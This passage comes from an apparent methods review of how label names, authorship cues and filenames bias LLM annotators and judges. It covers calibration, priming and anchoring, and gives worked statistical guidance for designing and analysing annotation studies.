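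"Poor" had less influence, with a median change of zero. One possible reason is that "optimal" is a technical term as well as praise. In this kind of problem it means the best solution within the budget, so a judge may treat it as a report that someone has already done the calculation. "Poor" conveys little except a low opinion. The experiment can't separate the effect of the praise from that of the technical claim. Doing so would require a name such as "impressive defender", which praises without making the technical claim. The experiment also has no condition with a distinctive but neutral name, such as "blue defender", to show how much of the change came from one plan standing out among seven anonymous ones.

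Names for the individual security measures mattered much less. Malacaria and Zhang replaced them all with codes such as "control_1" but kept the attack routes and the measures' effectiveness ratings. The best plan then scored 4.77 and the bad one 1.82, almost the same as before. The judges did not need descriptive names when the prompt supplied the facts in another form, but one loaded name changed the result even with those facts in the prompt.

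### "Your own selection" and "Document from Claude"

An author's name conveys praise or blame only indirectly, through what a judge expects from the author. Malacaria and Zhang tested this by showing each judge model another model's plan under the judge's own name. Compared with scores for anonymous plans, the average score changed by +0.33 for ChatGPT, +0.11 for Claude, −0.19 for Grok and −0.26 for Gemini, which averages to about zero.

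Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a more consistent effect when they left out the models' names. Ten models each repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200. Because the sentences in the list were fixed, a judge could not recognise its own work by its writing style. For each judge, the researchers paired one of its own selections with one from another model that it had scored almost equally without knowing the source of either. The judge then scored each selection twice on a 7-point scale, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

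Selections scored higher on all four criteria when they were presented as the judge's own. The difference was 0.29 points for coherence, 0.32 for whether the story was worth telling, 0.53 for originality and 0.57 for how much the elements depended on one another. The real source of the selections made no detectable difference.

These figures compare the two attributions with each other, so they overstate how much "your own" raised scores. On average across the ten judges, "your own" raised the overall score by about 0.15 points compared with no attribution, and "another language model" lowered it by about 0.28. Most of the gap therefore came from lower scores for text attributed to another model. Six judges raised their scores for "your own" and lowered them for "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably changed their scores only for "your own", and GPT-5.5 only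 for "another language model". Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either attribution.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals written by the same models. Compared with the other attribution, telling the judge that a proposal was its own raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24 on a 10-point scale, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. So "your own" doesn't simply act as praise that raises every score.

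A filename can also affect the score a model gives a text. For *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Popov asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. All four were written without AI. The filename was either "Document" or "Document from" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times. Compared with the plain and "Sergey" filenames, an AI name lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT and 0.20 for Gemini but raised it by 0.12 for Claude.

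Filenames had larger effects on individual documents than these small averages suggest. Claude scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename contained "Claude" than when it contained a rival's name, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Claude's bias also varied between texts in a second study, which used 90 AI-written texts. All three judges scored files with AI names lower than those with human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. But only about 18 percent of the variation that filenames caused in Claude's scores was the same across texts, compared with about 63 percent for the other two judges. Subtracting an average bias from Claude's scores would therefore remove little of the filename effect.

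How a judge receives the file may also matter. Popov had to send the filename as text in the prompt. In a small trial with files uploaded to Claude, the exam answer scored lower under Claude's name than under the plain filename, the reverse of the main result.

Popov and Malacaria and Zhang used model names and found no general preference for a judge's own, while Chae and colleagues used "your own" and did find one. The wording may explain the difference, because a judge told that a text is its own doesn't have to link a brand name to itself, and brand names have reputations that may work against self-preference. The tasks also differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

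Information about a text's human author can also affect how a model judges it. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news article, reports a strong bias against Chinese authorship in judgements of identical texts. Popov found only a small average disadvantage for "Chen" compared with "Sergey", about 0.05 points for Claude and Gemini and none for GPT. For Gemini, the direction of the effect varied by document, with differences ranging from −0.35 to +0.24.

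### What psychologists mean by priming

"Priming" may not be the right name for all these effects. *Priming*, a psychology text on a McGill University website, defines it as a gain in speed or accuracy after earlier exposure to relevant information, "without any intention or task related motivation." In the classic example, people confirm more quickly that "nurse" is a word if they have just read "doctor". The usual explanation, which *On the psychology of environmental preferences* summarises, is that activating one concept in memory also partly activates concepts linked to it.

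Social psychologists extended the idea to judgements. In *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation*, Higgins, Rholes and Jones (1977) exposed people to words such as "reckless" or "persistent" without drawing attention to the words, then had them read about a person. When a word could apply to the description, it affected how people judged that person. Effects of this kind have proved less reliable than the doctor-and-nurse effect, which *Priming of Social Distance?* counts among the unquestionably robust findings. A well-known 1979 study reported that hostile words made a person seem about 3 points more hostile on a 10-point scale, but McCarthy and Gervais detected no effect in a later study at several sites.

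Priming differs from ordinary inference because the earlier word is not presented as information about the thing people judge. In these experiments, nobody told participants that the person in the description was reckless. By that standard, most of the results above are not priming.

A party name identifies the speaker, so a model that uses it to interpret a vague statement is making an inference. The lack of party-specific effects on less divisive subjects supports this reading. The shifts that remained after the models were told to ignore the party are less clear, since either priming or continued inference from the party name could produce them. The judges gave too much weight to "optimal defender", a false claim about the plan, so their error was undue deference to a description rather than priming.

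Authorship has no bearing on whether 20 story elements fit together, so a model that changes its coherence score because of it is biased. But "your own selection" is still an explicit statement about the item. The filename comes closest to priming, because nobody presents it as evidence of quality, but it still suggests an author. Its effect also changed direction from one document to another, whereas a word's associations would more naturally push scores the same way each time. A purer test of priming would put "optimal" or "hateful" in an unrelated passage before the text to be judged, so the word could not describe that text.

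### Repeated words in models and people

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, studied a simpler effect, repetition priming, in which an earlier encounter with a word makes the same word easier to process. They asked 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to classify 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Seven were base models and eight were instruction-tuned. Each noun appeared four times, with between 1 and 15 other words in between. The researchers measured

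margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer)

and subtracted the margin at the first appearance from later ones. A positive result means that repetition helped.

By the fourth appearance, the margin had risen by 5.0 to 6.9 in every base model. A rise of 5 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 150. The number of intervening words made no detectable difference to this rise. In the instruction-tuned models, the change in margin ranged from a gain of 3.8 to a loss of 4.1, and for most of them repetition helped less when more words intervened. When forty people did a matched task, repetition cut their response time from 648 to 539 milliseconds and raised their accuracy from 92.3 to 97.1 percent. Their gain in speed shrank when more words intervened, as the benefit did in most of the instruction-tuned models, but repetition never made people worse.

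Most of the base models' gain probably came from copying earlier answers rather than from priming in the strict sense. The prompt contained those answers, so a model seeing "tiger" again could copy "living" from beside its earlier appearance. When Ren and Wang replaced the answers with dots, the base models' average gain dropped to 0.70, about 15 percent of its original size. With the dots, repetition lowered the instruction-tuned models' margin by 2.36 on average, but a prompt full of missing answers is unusual and may have disrupted these models for other reasons.

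In another test, models learned to answer with the letters A and B, and the researchers then swapped what the letters stood for, so that copying an old answer would be a mistake. Three of the seven base models still did significantly better on words they had seen before than on new ones, but none of the instruction-tuned models did. The three models' advantage is the best evidence here for priming, since it came from the word itself and not from its earlier label.

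The study gives little reason to expect the same effect in the instruction-tuned models that researchers normally use for annotation, at least at these sizes. It also measured whether repeating a neutral noun helps a model classify that noun. If a loaded word made another text seem worse, that would be a different kind of priming, closer to the less reliable effects on human judgement.

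## Five explanations and what each predicts

At least five mechanisms could make a model's answers depend on the label names, and more than one may operate in the same prompt.

If semantic anchoring explains the errors, they should follow the label name's ordinary meaning and become more frequent the further the definition departs from that meaning. Errors that follow no consistent pattern, or that are just as common with a conventional definition, would be evidence against semantic anchoring.

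If priming is the explanation, a loaded word should change the model's judgements wherever it appears, even where it carries no information. For example, a remark about "hateful" weather placed before an unrelated post should affect whether the model flags the post.

Output-token bias is a model's preference for certain label strings regardless of the text. The model should show this preference even when there is no text to classify, and should still prefer the same strings when their definitions change.

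The lookup explanation applies when the label name is a code. The model has to match the text to a definition and then match that definition to a code such as LABEL_7, and it can get the first step right but the second wrong. If this explanation is correct, accuracy should drop for conventional and unusual categories alike, and the drop should shrink if the model reasons in writing before it answers.

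Safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful output, might also make it too reluctant or too eager to apply condemning labels. If so, the tendency should be weaker in the model's base version, which has not had this training.

| Explanation | Placeholders | Neutral descriptive names | Reassigned labels | Loaded words outside the label list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic anchoring | Fewer errors where the definition is unusual, more where it is incomplete | Little change if the description means the same as the old name | The model keeps giving the usual label | No effect unless the word is informative |
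| Priming | The shift shrinks, but loaded words in the definition still act | As with placeholders | Little change, since the same words remain in the prompt | Judgements shift even if the word is irrelevant |
| Output-token bias | The model may favour some codes over others | The preference changes with the new string | An overused name stays overused | No direct effect |
| Lookup cost | More errors everywhere, fewer with reasoning | No loss | Scattered errors, fewer with reasoning | No effect |
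| Safety training | Reluctance or eagerness disappears | It mostly disappears | It moves with the condemning name | No effect if the labels are neutral |

### Output-token bias and contextual calibration

Output-token bias has the most direct evidence, because researchers can measure it without giving the model any text to classify. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 sort encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics. It answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, it tended to choose names that are more common in ordinary text, with a correlation of 0.67. Demonstrations added other biases. After three favourable film reviews followed by an unfavourable one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90 percent of reviews negative, apparently because that label came last.

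*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a related disadvantage for rare phrasings. A model spreads its probability over every possible answer, including synonyms that are not on the list. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give most of the probability to "bathtub" and little to the listed answer, "whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues therefore divide each answer's probability by its probability after a short generic phrase. On film reviews, this raised the accuracy of GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version from 54.5 to 80.0 percent. Competition from unlisted synonyms probably matters less in annotation prompts that list the valid names. The models in Li and colleagues' stance experiments gave one of the listed names in more than 95 percent of cases, but some still gave "support" or "con" far too often, as output-token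 bias predicts.

Contextual calibration, the correction that Zhao and colleagues propose, uses a similar division:

1. Put an input without content, such as "N/A", in place of the text and record each label's probability.
2. Divide each label's probability for a real text by its probability for the empty input.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8 percent positive. Suppose it then gives a real review a 60 percent probability of being positive:

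| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the review (invented) | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| First row divided by second | 0.971 | 1.047 |
| Calibrated probability | 0.481 | 0.519 |

The answer changes to "Negative", because the model gave "Positive" a slightly lower probability with the review than without one. In effect, calibration raises the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. Zhao and colleagues found that for one sentiment prompt the best cut-off was 0.68, at which GPT-3 was 94 percent accurate.

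With two labels, this correction multiplies the odds of "Positive" by the same number for every text, here about 0.62, so the texts stay in the same order from most to least positive. A fixed output-token bias therefore has the same effect as moving the classification threshold. It changes accuracy and estimated prevalence but not the area under the curve (AUC), which depends only on the order. If renaming a label changes the AUC, a fixed bias can't be the whole explanation. This reasoning fails when each text comes with its own retrieved demonstrations, because the bias may then differ from text to text.

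Testing a model with an empty input can also miss biases that depend on the subject of the text. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave the base model GPT-J random English words to label as "neutral" or "hate", and it favored neither. When they drew the random words from a collection of tweets used in hate speech research, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, even though the words formed no sentences and about half of the tweets were not hateful.

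Fei and colleagues therefore calibrate with random words from the texts they want to classify. Suppose GPT-J gives a tweet a probability of 0.90 for "hate" and 0.10 for "neutral". Calibrating with ordinary English words, which favour neither label, would leave these probabilities unchanged. But suppose random words from the tweets get 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral". Dividing by these gives 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95 for "hate" and 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.0 for "neutral", which rescale to probabilities of 0.32 and 0.68. Across 24 datasets, this method improved GPT-J's average macro-F1 by 20 percent.

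The bias towards "hate" depends on what the word means. It did not occur when Fei and colleagues named the same categories "favor" and "against", or "X" and "Y". The tweets' vocabulary was evidently associated with the word "hate", so this bias falls somewhere between output-token bias and anchoring.

Before calibration, GPT-J also scored higher with either of those substitute pairs than with "neutral" and "hate". After calibration with the tweets' own words, "neutral" and "hate" scored highest. The familiar names had carried useful information, but a badly placed threshold had lowered their scores. Someone who ran a placeholder test without calibrating would have concluded that the names only did harm. "Favor" and "against" scored lowest after calibration, below even "X" and "Y". Lookup cost doesn't predict that, but anchoring does, because a word whose meaning doesn't fit the task can mislead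 the model in a way that a meaningless letter can't.

One of Krishna Kumar's results also looks like output-token bias. Without demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly judged whether two questions were duplicates only 40.6 percent of the time. Eight demonstrations with flipped labels raised its accuracy to 71.6 percent. Seeing both labels in use probably corrected a strong preference for one of them, since the model can't have learned the right answers from labels that were all wrong.

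Calibration has limits. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that "N/A" is not always free of content. In a task about whether one text follows from another, using "N/A" for both texts biases the model towards "entailment" because the texts match. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that contextual calibration often assumes single-token labels, but labels in a codebook can vary in length, from RIOT to GOV_ATTACK_ON_NONSTATE_COMBATANTS. The method also needs the probability of each label, and these probabilities are not available from some commercial models.

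### Separating anchoring from lookup cost

Anchoring and lookup cost can both explain why a placeholder lowers accuracy, but they make different predictions when a familiar name is attached to the wrong definition. Under lookup cost alone, the name AID attached to the definition of a threat should be about as hard to use as LABEL_7, because the model has to look up the definition in both cases. Under anchoring, AID should be harder to use than LABEL_7.

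The results mostly favour anchoring. In Mishra and colleagues' swap tests with the old demonstrations, neutral identifiers did better than the familiar names for both models and all three datasets, though sometimes only slightly. The typed decision model is even clearer evidence, because it did far worse with misleading names than with arbitrary ones.

But anchoring can't explain the many answers on the Pakistani reports that matched neither the usual label nor the reassigned one. Those answers fit lookup cost better.

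Reasoning also helped where the lookup cost explanation predicts it should. When He and colleagues tested the enriched codebook, reasoning helped much more with placeholders than with ordinary names. On their full set of political events, it gave no advantage over either plain codebook when the names were ordinary. But reasoning may also have helped the models cope with the original names left in the prompts.

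Anchoring also predicts more errors as a definition moves away from ordinary usage, and Halterman and Keith warn researchers to expect systematic errors then. In one of their examples, the manifesto codebook states that WELFARE_POSITIVE "excludes education", but Mistral-7B labelled a sentence in favour of education funding "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)". This fits anchoring, because welfare can include schooling in everyday speech. But the model also named the right category, so it may instead have failed to choose between the two.

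Casanova and colleagues provide broader evidence. They found that models tended to be more accurate when their own idea of toxicity was closer to the written definition. This held for every kind of prompt they tried, including prompts that contained the definition. If the definition had fully replaced a model's own idea, the match between the two should no longer have mattered. However, differences in the models' general ability could also explain the link.

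A more decisive experiment would use several versions of one definition, from conventional to very unusual. Models would classify the same texts under each version, once with the familiar name and once with a code. Lookup cost predicts that the code will do worse by about the same amount under every version. Anchoring predicts that the name will help while the definition is conventional and hurt once it becomes unusual enough. Reassignment tests can't show this shift because they use only definitions that belong to other categories.

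### Measuring a label's meaning inside the model

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their audit does not identify what inside a model causes its answers. Two 2026 studies examined the internal calculations, but only in small models that learned from demonstrations rather than definitions.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used prompts with twelve labelled sentences and no instructions. In one task, the model had to distinguish sentences about animals from sentences about food. The labels were the ordinary words, the same words exchanged, or arbitrary strings such as "foo" and "bar". For each prompt, the researchers calculated

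margin = log P(label the demonstrations call for) − log P(other label)

The logarithm is natural, so each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With ordinary labels, the demonstrations and the words' meanings favour the same answer. With exchanged labels, they favour opposite answers. This allows a simple separation:

part that follows the demonstrations = (ordinary margin + exchanged margin) / 2

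part that follows the meaning = (ordinary margin − exchanged margin) / 2

A fixed preference for one of the two words would largely cancel out if the test contained both kinds of sentence in similar numbers, so the meaning part should contain little output-token bias. The average margins for four sizes of the Qwen3 base model were:

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
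| "Foo" and "bar" | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| Exchanged labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part that follows the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows the meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two parts cancel almost exactly. Both grow with model size, but the demonstration part grows faster, which helps explain why larger models in earlier studies followed flipped labels more often. At every size, the models followed the demonstrations more strongly with "foo" and "bar" than with exchanged words, as anchoring predicts.

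The table also gives a rough estimate of lookup cost. "Foo" has no relevant meaning, so if codes were as easy to use as words, the margin with arbitrary labels would equal the demonstration part. It is lower at every size. In the 4B model, replacing the ordinary labels with "foo" and "bar" lowered the margin by 3.78. About two thirds of that drop came from the loss of meaning, and the rest came from weaker use of the demonstrations. The share from weaker use of the demonstrations was between 33 and 40 percent at all four sizes. This calculation assumes that the two parts add together, and the share could be quite different in a prompt with written definitions.

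Gao and Gao also found that the two parts take different routes through the model. In the middle layers, attention heads, which carry information from one position in the prompt to another, record at each label what kind of sentence came before it. Later heads find the labels whose sentences match the new one and copy them. More heads can copy a word like "animal" than an arbitrary string, which may be why codes are at a disadvantage. The influence of meaning mostly bypasses this copying. Disabling the feed-forward networks outside a group of late layers reduced the margin by 3.8 with ordinary labels but by only 1.1 with arbitrary ones. So a model can learn a new mapping from its demonstrations and still give the usual label, because the two influences compete and meaning may be stronger.

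Liu found that demonstrations can also override meaning in a model's later layers. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", Llama-3.2-1B still favoured "dog" for descriptions of dogs almost every time in layers 9 to 11 of its 16 layers, but by layer 14 it never did. Liu obtained these intermediate answers with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer. With mixed labels, the share of correct answers also fell, from nearly 100 to 49 percent, so the later layers reduced accuracy even without misleading demonstrations.

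To test for cause and effect, Liu copied internal activity from the mixed-label prompt into the all-"cat" prompt at five layers. This restored 89 percent of the lost probability of "dog". After calibration, the two kinds of prompt still differed by 40 percentage points, so a simple preference for the string "cat" does not explain the whole effect. The result counts against the strongest form of anchoring, in which a prompt cannot displace a label's ordinary meaning.

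Li and colleagues found that better label names tend to produce fewer extreme neuron outputs. This finding is harder to use as evidence for one explanation over the others, because any of the five mechanisms might cause it.

### Condemning labels and safety training

Suppose a model flags fewer posts when the label is "hateful" than when it is "Category A". Priming, output-token bias and safety training could each reduce the number flagged, and using the placeholder "Category A" removes all three influences. Anchoring could also reduce it if the everyday meaning of "hateful" is narrower than the definition.

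Priming has the weakest support. The party names and filenames in earlier experiments suggested who had written a text, so their effects don't show that a condemning word makes an unrelated text look worse.

Safety training is a plausible explanation but has barely been tested. GPT-J had no safety training, yet it labelled most of the tweets in Fei and colleagues' hate speech task as hateful, so a model can overuse the hateful label without it. Similar biases also occur in instruction-tuned models. Calibrating text-davinci-002 with words from the texts raised its macro-F1 from 64.1 to 68.1 on three sets of tweets, even when the prompt included task instructions.

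A direct test requires comparing base and tuned versions of the same model. Krishna Kumar tested such a pair on hate speech, but the published accuracy figures don't show which version was more likely to label a text hateful. Casanova and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results don't allow this comparison.

Gao and Gao compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B. With tuning, the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and the part that follows meaning both became about 2.5 times as large, rising to 7.30 and 6.75 respectively. They had expected only the part that follows meaning to grow. Tuning made the model more decisive but hardly changed the balance between the two parts. None of the labels expressed condemnation, and the closest were words for good and bad sentiment, so the experiment provides little evidence about labels such as "hateful" or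 "toxic".

A clear difference between a base model and its tuned version could come from instruction tuning as well as safety training. A better comparison would use two versions with the same instruction tuning, only one of which had safety training. Both would classify the same posts under the same definition, with the label named in turn "hateful", a neutral description and a code. In a further condition, the label would be a code and the word "hateful" would appear only in an unrelated sentence. If adding that sentence changed the classifications, that would be evidence of priming. A larger gap between "hateful" and the neutral description in the safety-trained version would be evidence for the safety-training explanation.

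Calibration would help identify output-token bias in the same experiment, but it could not rule out safety training as the cause. Safety training might make the word "hateful" less probable after any text, in which case calibration would remove that effect along with every other fixed preference. Comparing the probability of "hateful" after an empty input in the versions with and without safety training would show whether the training had created the bias.

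## How an annotation study can test for label-name effects

The missing comparison for words like "hateful" is between label names that condemn more or less strongly but have the same definition. A research team can make this comparison on its own texts with six prompts, which use three kinds of label name, each with and without the definition.

### Six prompts and two comparisons

The invented example in the first section compared the names "hateful" and "Category A". The table adds a neutral descriptive name and a second row without the definition. It shows the share of 1,000 posts that the model flags. All the figures are invented.

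| | "hateful" | "attack on a group" | "Category A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the definition | 9.0% | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| Without the definition | 7.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |

When the prompt includes the definition, replacing "hateful" with "attack on a group" raises the share by 4.5 points. This estimates the effect of evaluative charge, because both names describe the category but only "hateful" expresses condemnation. Replacing "attack on a group" with "Category A" adds 1 point, which estimates the combined effect of losing the name's information and any difficulty in using a code. Testing only "hateful" and "Category A" would show the total difference of 5.5 points without separating these two steps.

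In the second row, which omits the definition, the evaluative difference is 7 points, so the definition removes about a third of the name's effect. In the last cell, the model has no information about what "Category A" means, so its answers can only reflect a preference for one code or one position in the list. A share far from 50 percent would be a sign of output-token bias.

The estimate of evaluative charge depends on how closely the two names match in meaning. "Attack on a group" might cover abuse of a football club's supporters, which many people wouldn't call hateful. A team can check the match by showing people borderline posts without the definition and asking which name fits. If people apply the names to different kinds of target, the names differ in what they describe as well as in charge. The definition may also use condemning language, so a team interested in the effect of condemnation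 anywhere in the prompt needs a second, neutrally worded definition.

### Preparing the prompts

Mishra and colleagues provide a good model for keeping everything else constant. Their six prompts contain the same query and differ only in the label information and the one instruction sentence that refers to it. Their prompts also show how easily label names can remain. One has no label list or definitions, but label names still appear on its eight examples and in two sample answers in the closing reminder. This was intentional in their study but would spoil a placeholder test. The team should search the complete prompt, as the software sends it, for every form of the old name, including in any written reasoning and the final question.

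Codes can introduce their own bias. In five factorial experiments on judging similarity, *Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts* found that the order and labels of the response options affected the answers of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Each code should therefore stand for each category equally often, and the order of the categories should be varied separately. With two categories, this takes four versions of the prompt. With twelve, the team can make twelve versions by shifting the codes one place at a time, and shuffle the order of the categories in each. The digits 0 and 1 are poor codes because 1 often means "yes".

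The study also needs several names of each kind. "Toxic" and "hateful" are both condemning terms, yet they gave different results in earlier experiments, so a difference between "hateful" and one neutral phrase may be specific to those words. With three or four names of each kind, the team can check whether the difference between kinds is larger than the differences within them. Adding texts doesn't help, because a study that labels 10,000 posts under two names still compares only two names.

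The same prompt can give different labels when run twice, even with identical settings. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, attribute this partly to small numerical differences that build up because the hardware does many calculations in parallel. Before judging the effect of a name change, the team should repeat each prompt, and also run it with the category order reversed, to measure how much the labels vary when the names stay the same.

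The team should choose its main prompt before it sees any results. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, warn that rewording a prompt until it scores well fits it to one set of texts. They recommend taking demonstrations from one set of human-labelled texts, comparing prompts on a second and reporting the final score on a third that nobody has used. A simpler alternative is to give the model exactly the codebook that the human coders received. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter safeguard, which is to preregister the study for a model that doesn't exist yet, so that researchers can't try out prompts on it in advance.

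McLaren and colleagues' results also support crossing names with definitions in the six prompts instead of testing each separately. They compared six open models on four political science tasks and found that the effect of one choice usually depended on the others. On a task about how distant environmental damage seems, for example, asking Llama 3.1 to reason step by step raised its F1 from 0.57 to 0.64, while asking it to play an expert lowered it to 0.23. Neither technique helped consistently across models and tasks. McLaren and colleagues ran each condition only once, so some smaller differences may be noise.

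### Comparing the answers text by text

The same texts appear under every name, so the analysis should be paired, which means comparing the two answers to each text. Suppose a team has 1,000 human-labelled texts and replaces its label names:

| | Right under new names | Wrong under new names |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under old names** | 720 | 80 |
| **Wrong under old names** | 50 | 150 |

Accuracy falls from 80 to 77 percent. Let b be the 80 texts that became wrong, c the 50 that became right and n the total. Then

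fall in accuracy = (b − c) / n = 0.030

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √129.1 / 1,000 = 0.0114

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 0.8 to 5.2 points. McNemar's test uses only the texts that changed and checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would produce:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 900 / 130 = 6.9

This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5 percent level, and gives a p-value of about 0.009. If the team had treated the two runs as separate samples of 1,000 texts each, the interval would have run from −0.6 to 6.6 points, and the fall would have looked compatible with chance.

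Now suppose that 100 texts become wrong and 100 become right. Accuracy is unchanged and McNemar's statistic is zero, but 200 labels differ. In a two-category task, this could happen in very different ways:

| | All changes towards "hateful" | Changes in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| New false positives | 100 | 50 |
| New false negatives | 0 | 50 |
| False positives corrected | 0 | 50 |
| False negatives corrected | 100 | 50 |
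| Change in accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Change in estimated prevalence | +20 points | 0 |

The first column shows a threshold shift that would badly distort an estimate of how common hateful posts are. The second may show mostly noise, which the repeated runs can confirm. The team should therefore report false positives, false negatives and prevalence separately, along with the number of changed labels and invalid answers. The team can count changed labels and estimate the shift in prevalence on its whole collection, because neither requires human labels.

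If the team tests several names of each kind and repeats the runs, it will have many answers for each text, and these are not independent. It can average each text's answers within each kind of name before comparing the kinds. To generalise beyond the names it chose, it must also account for variation between names, for instance by resampling both texts and names when it calculates the confidence interval.

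### How a label name can produce a false finding

Most researchers annotate texts to compare groups or periods. If a label name causes errors mostly in one group's texts, it can distort the comparison while barely changing accuracy.

Suppose a team collects 1,000 posts from supporters of each of two parties, and 100 posts in each group are hateful. In the first group, 90 of these are blatant and 10 are veiled, while in the second, 40 are blatant and 60 are veiled. When the label is named "hateful", the model flags every blatant post, only half of the veiled ones, and no others. It therefore flags 95 posts in the first group and 70 in the second. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), although the groups contain equally many hateful posts and the model classifies about 98 percent of all posts correctly. If the model also flagged the remaining veiled posts under a neutral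 name, the difference would disappear.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* likewise warns that labels that are 95 percent accurate can bias an estimate if the errors are related to the variables under study. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that different models make different errors, so the estimate also depends on which model the researcher picks. In *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026), the most accurate set-up tested on one dataset produced a significant effect in the wrong direction.

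In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each model's labels. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion, deliberately or by accident, because of the choice of model, prompt or settings.

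The table shows error rates in percent for some of the models, and for labels assigned at random:

| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random assignment | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

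The first column covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those for which they did. The overall risk is the sum of the three rates divided by two, which gives the two kinds of hypothesis equal weight. The paper's summary that leading models reach wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of hypotheses therefore holds only if half of the hypotheses are true. Its table of recommendations gives 27 percent for the largest models and 47 percent for the smallest, which doesn't match the main results. Even when a model correctly found an effect, its estimate of the effect's size was off by 41 to 77 percent on average.

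High accuracy gave limited protection. On one task, a model with a weighted F1 of 0.93 still had a risk of 50 percent. Deliberate manipulation was also easy, since at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses that had none. With around a hundred combinations, some false positives would be likely even if the labels had no systematic bias, but the figure was still 69.7 percent with only the seven best models.

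These rates partly reflect how Baumann and colleagues define an error. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's labels give p = 0.06, that counts as a missed effect, although the two results are nearly the same. Error rates approached 70 percent near the 0.05 threshold but remained substantial further away, so borderline cases don't explain all the errors. The models tested were also from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

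The study did not vary label names separately. Using demonstrations and writing more detailed prompts together accounted for about 0.1 percent of the explained variation in risk. This does not show that wording is unimportant, because neither feature captures the choice of label name and the whole analysis explained only 15 percent of the variation.

### What human labels can correct

Baumann and colleagues found that the best protection was to have people label some of the texts. Analyses that used 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model labels had a false-positive rate of about 10 percent, compared with 30 to 38 percent for analyses that used uncorrected model labels. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20 percent. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled texts lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

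Baumann and colleagues also tested two statistical corrections, design-based supervised learning (DSL) and confidence-driven inference (CDI), which use a human-labelled sample to estimate and remove the model's errors. CDI reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections missed real effects more often than mixing human and model labels without correction, by up to 60 percentage points. They therefore recommend either CDI or human labels alone for claiming a new discovery, and the uncorrected mixture when missing a real effect would be worse than a false positive.

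The logic is easiest to follow for prevalence, where a related method called prediction-powered inference uses this formula:

corrected share = model's share in all texts − (model's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

Suppose people label a random sample of 500 posts and find 9.8 percent hateful. In the invented example, the corrected figures would be:

| Label name | Model's share, all texts | Model's share, sample | Human share, sample | Corrected share |
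|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hateful" | 9.0% | 8.8% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| "Category A" | 14.5% | 14.4% | 9.8% | 9.9% |

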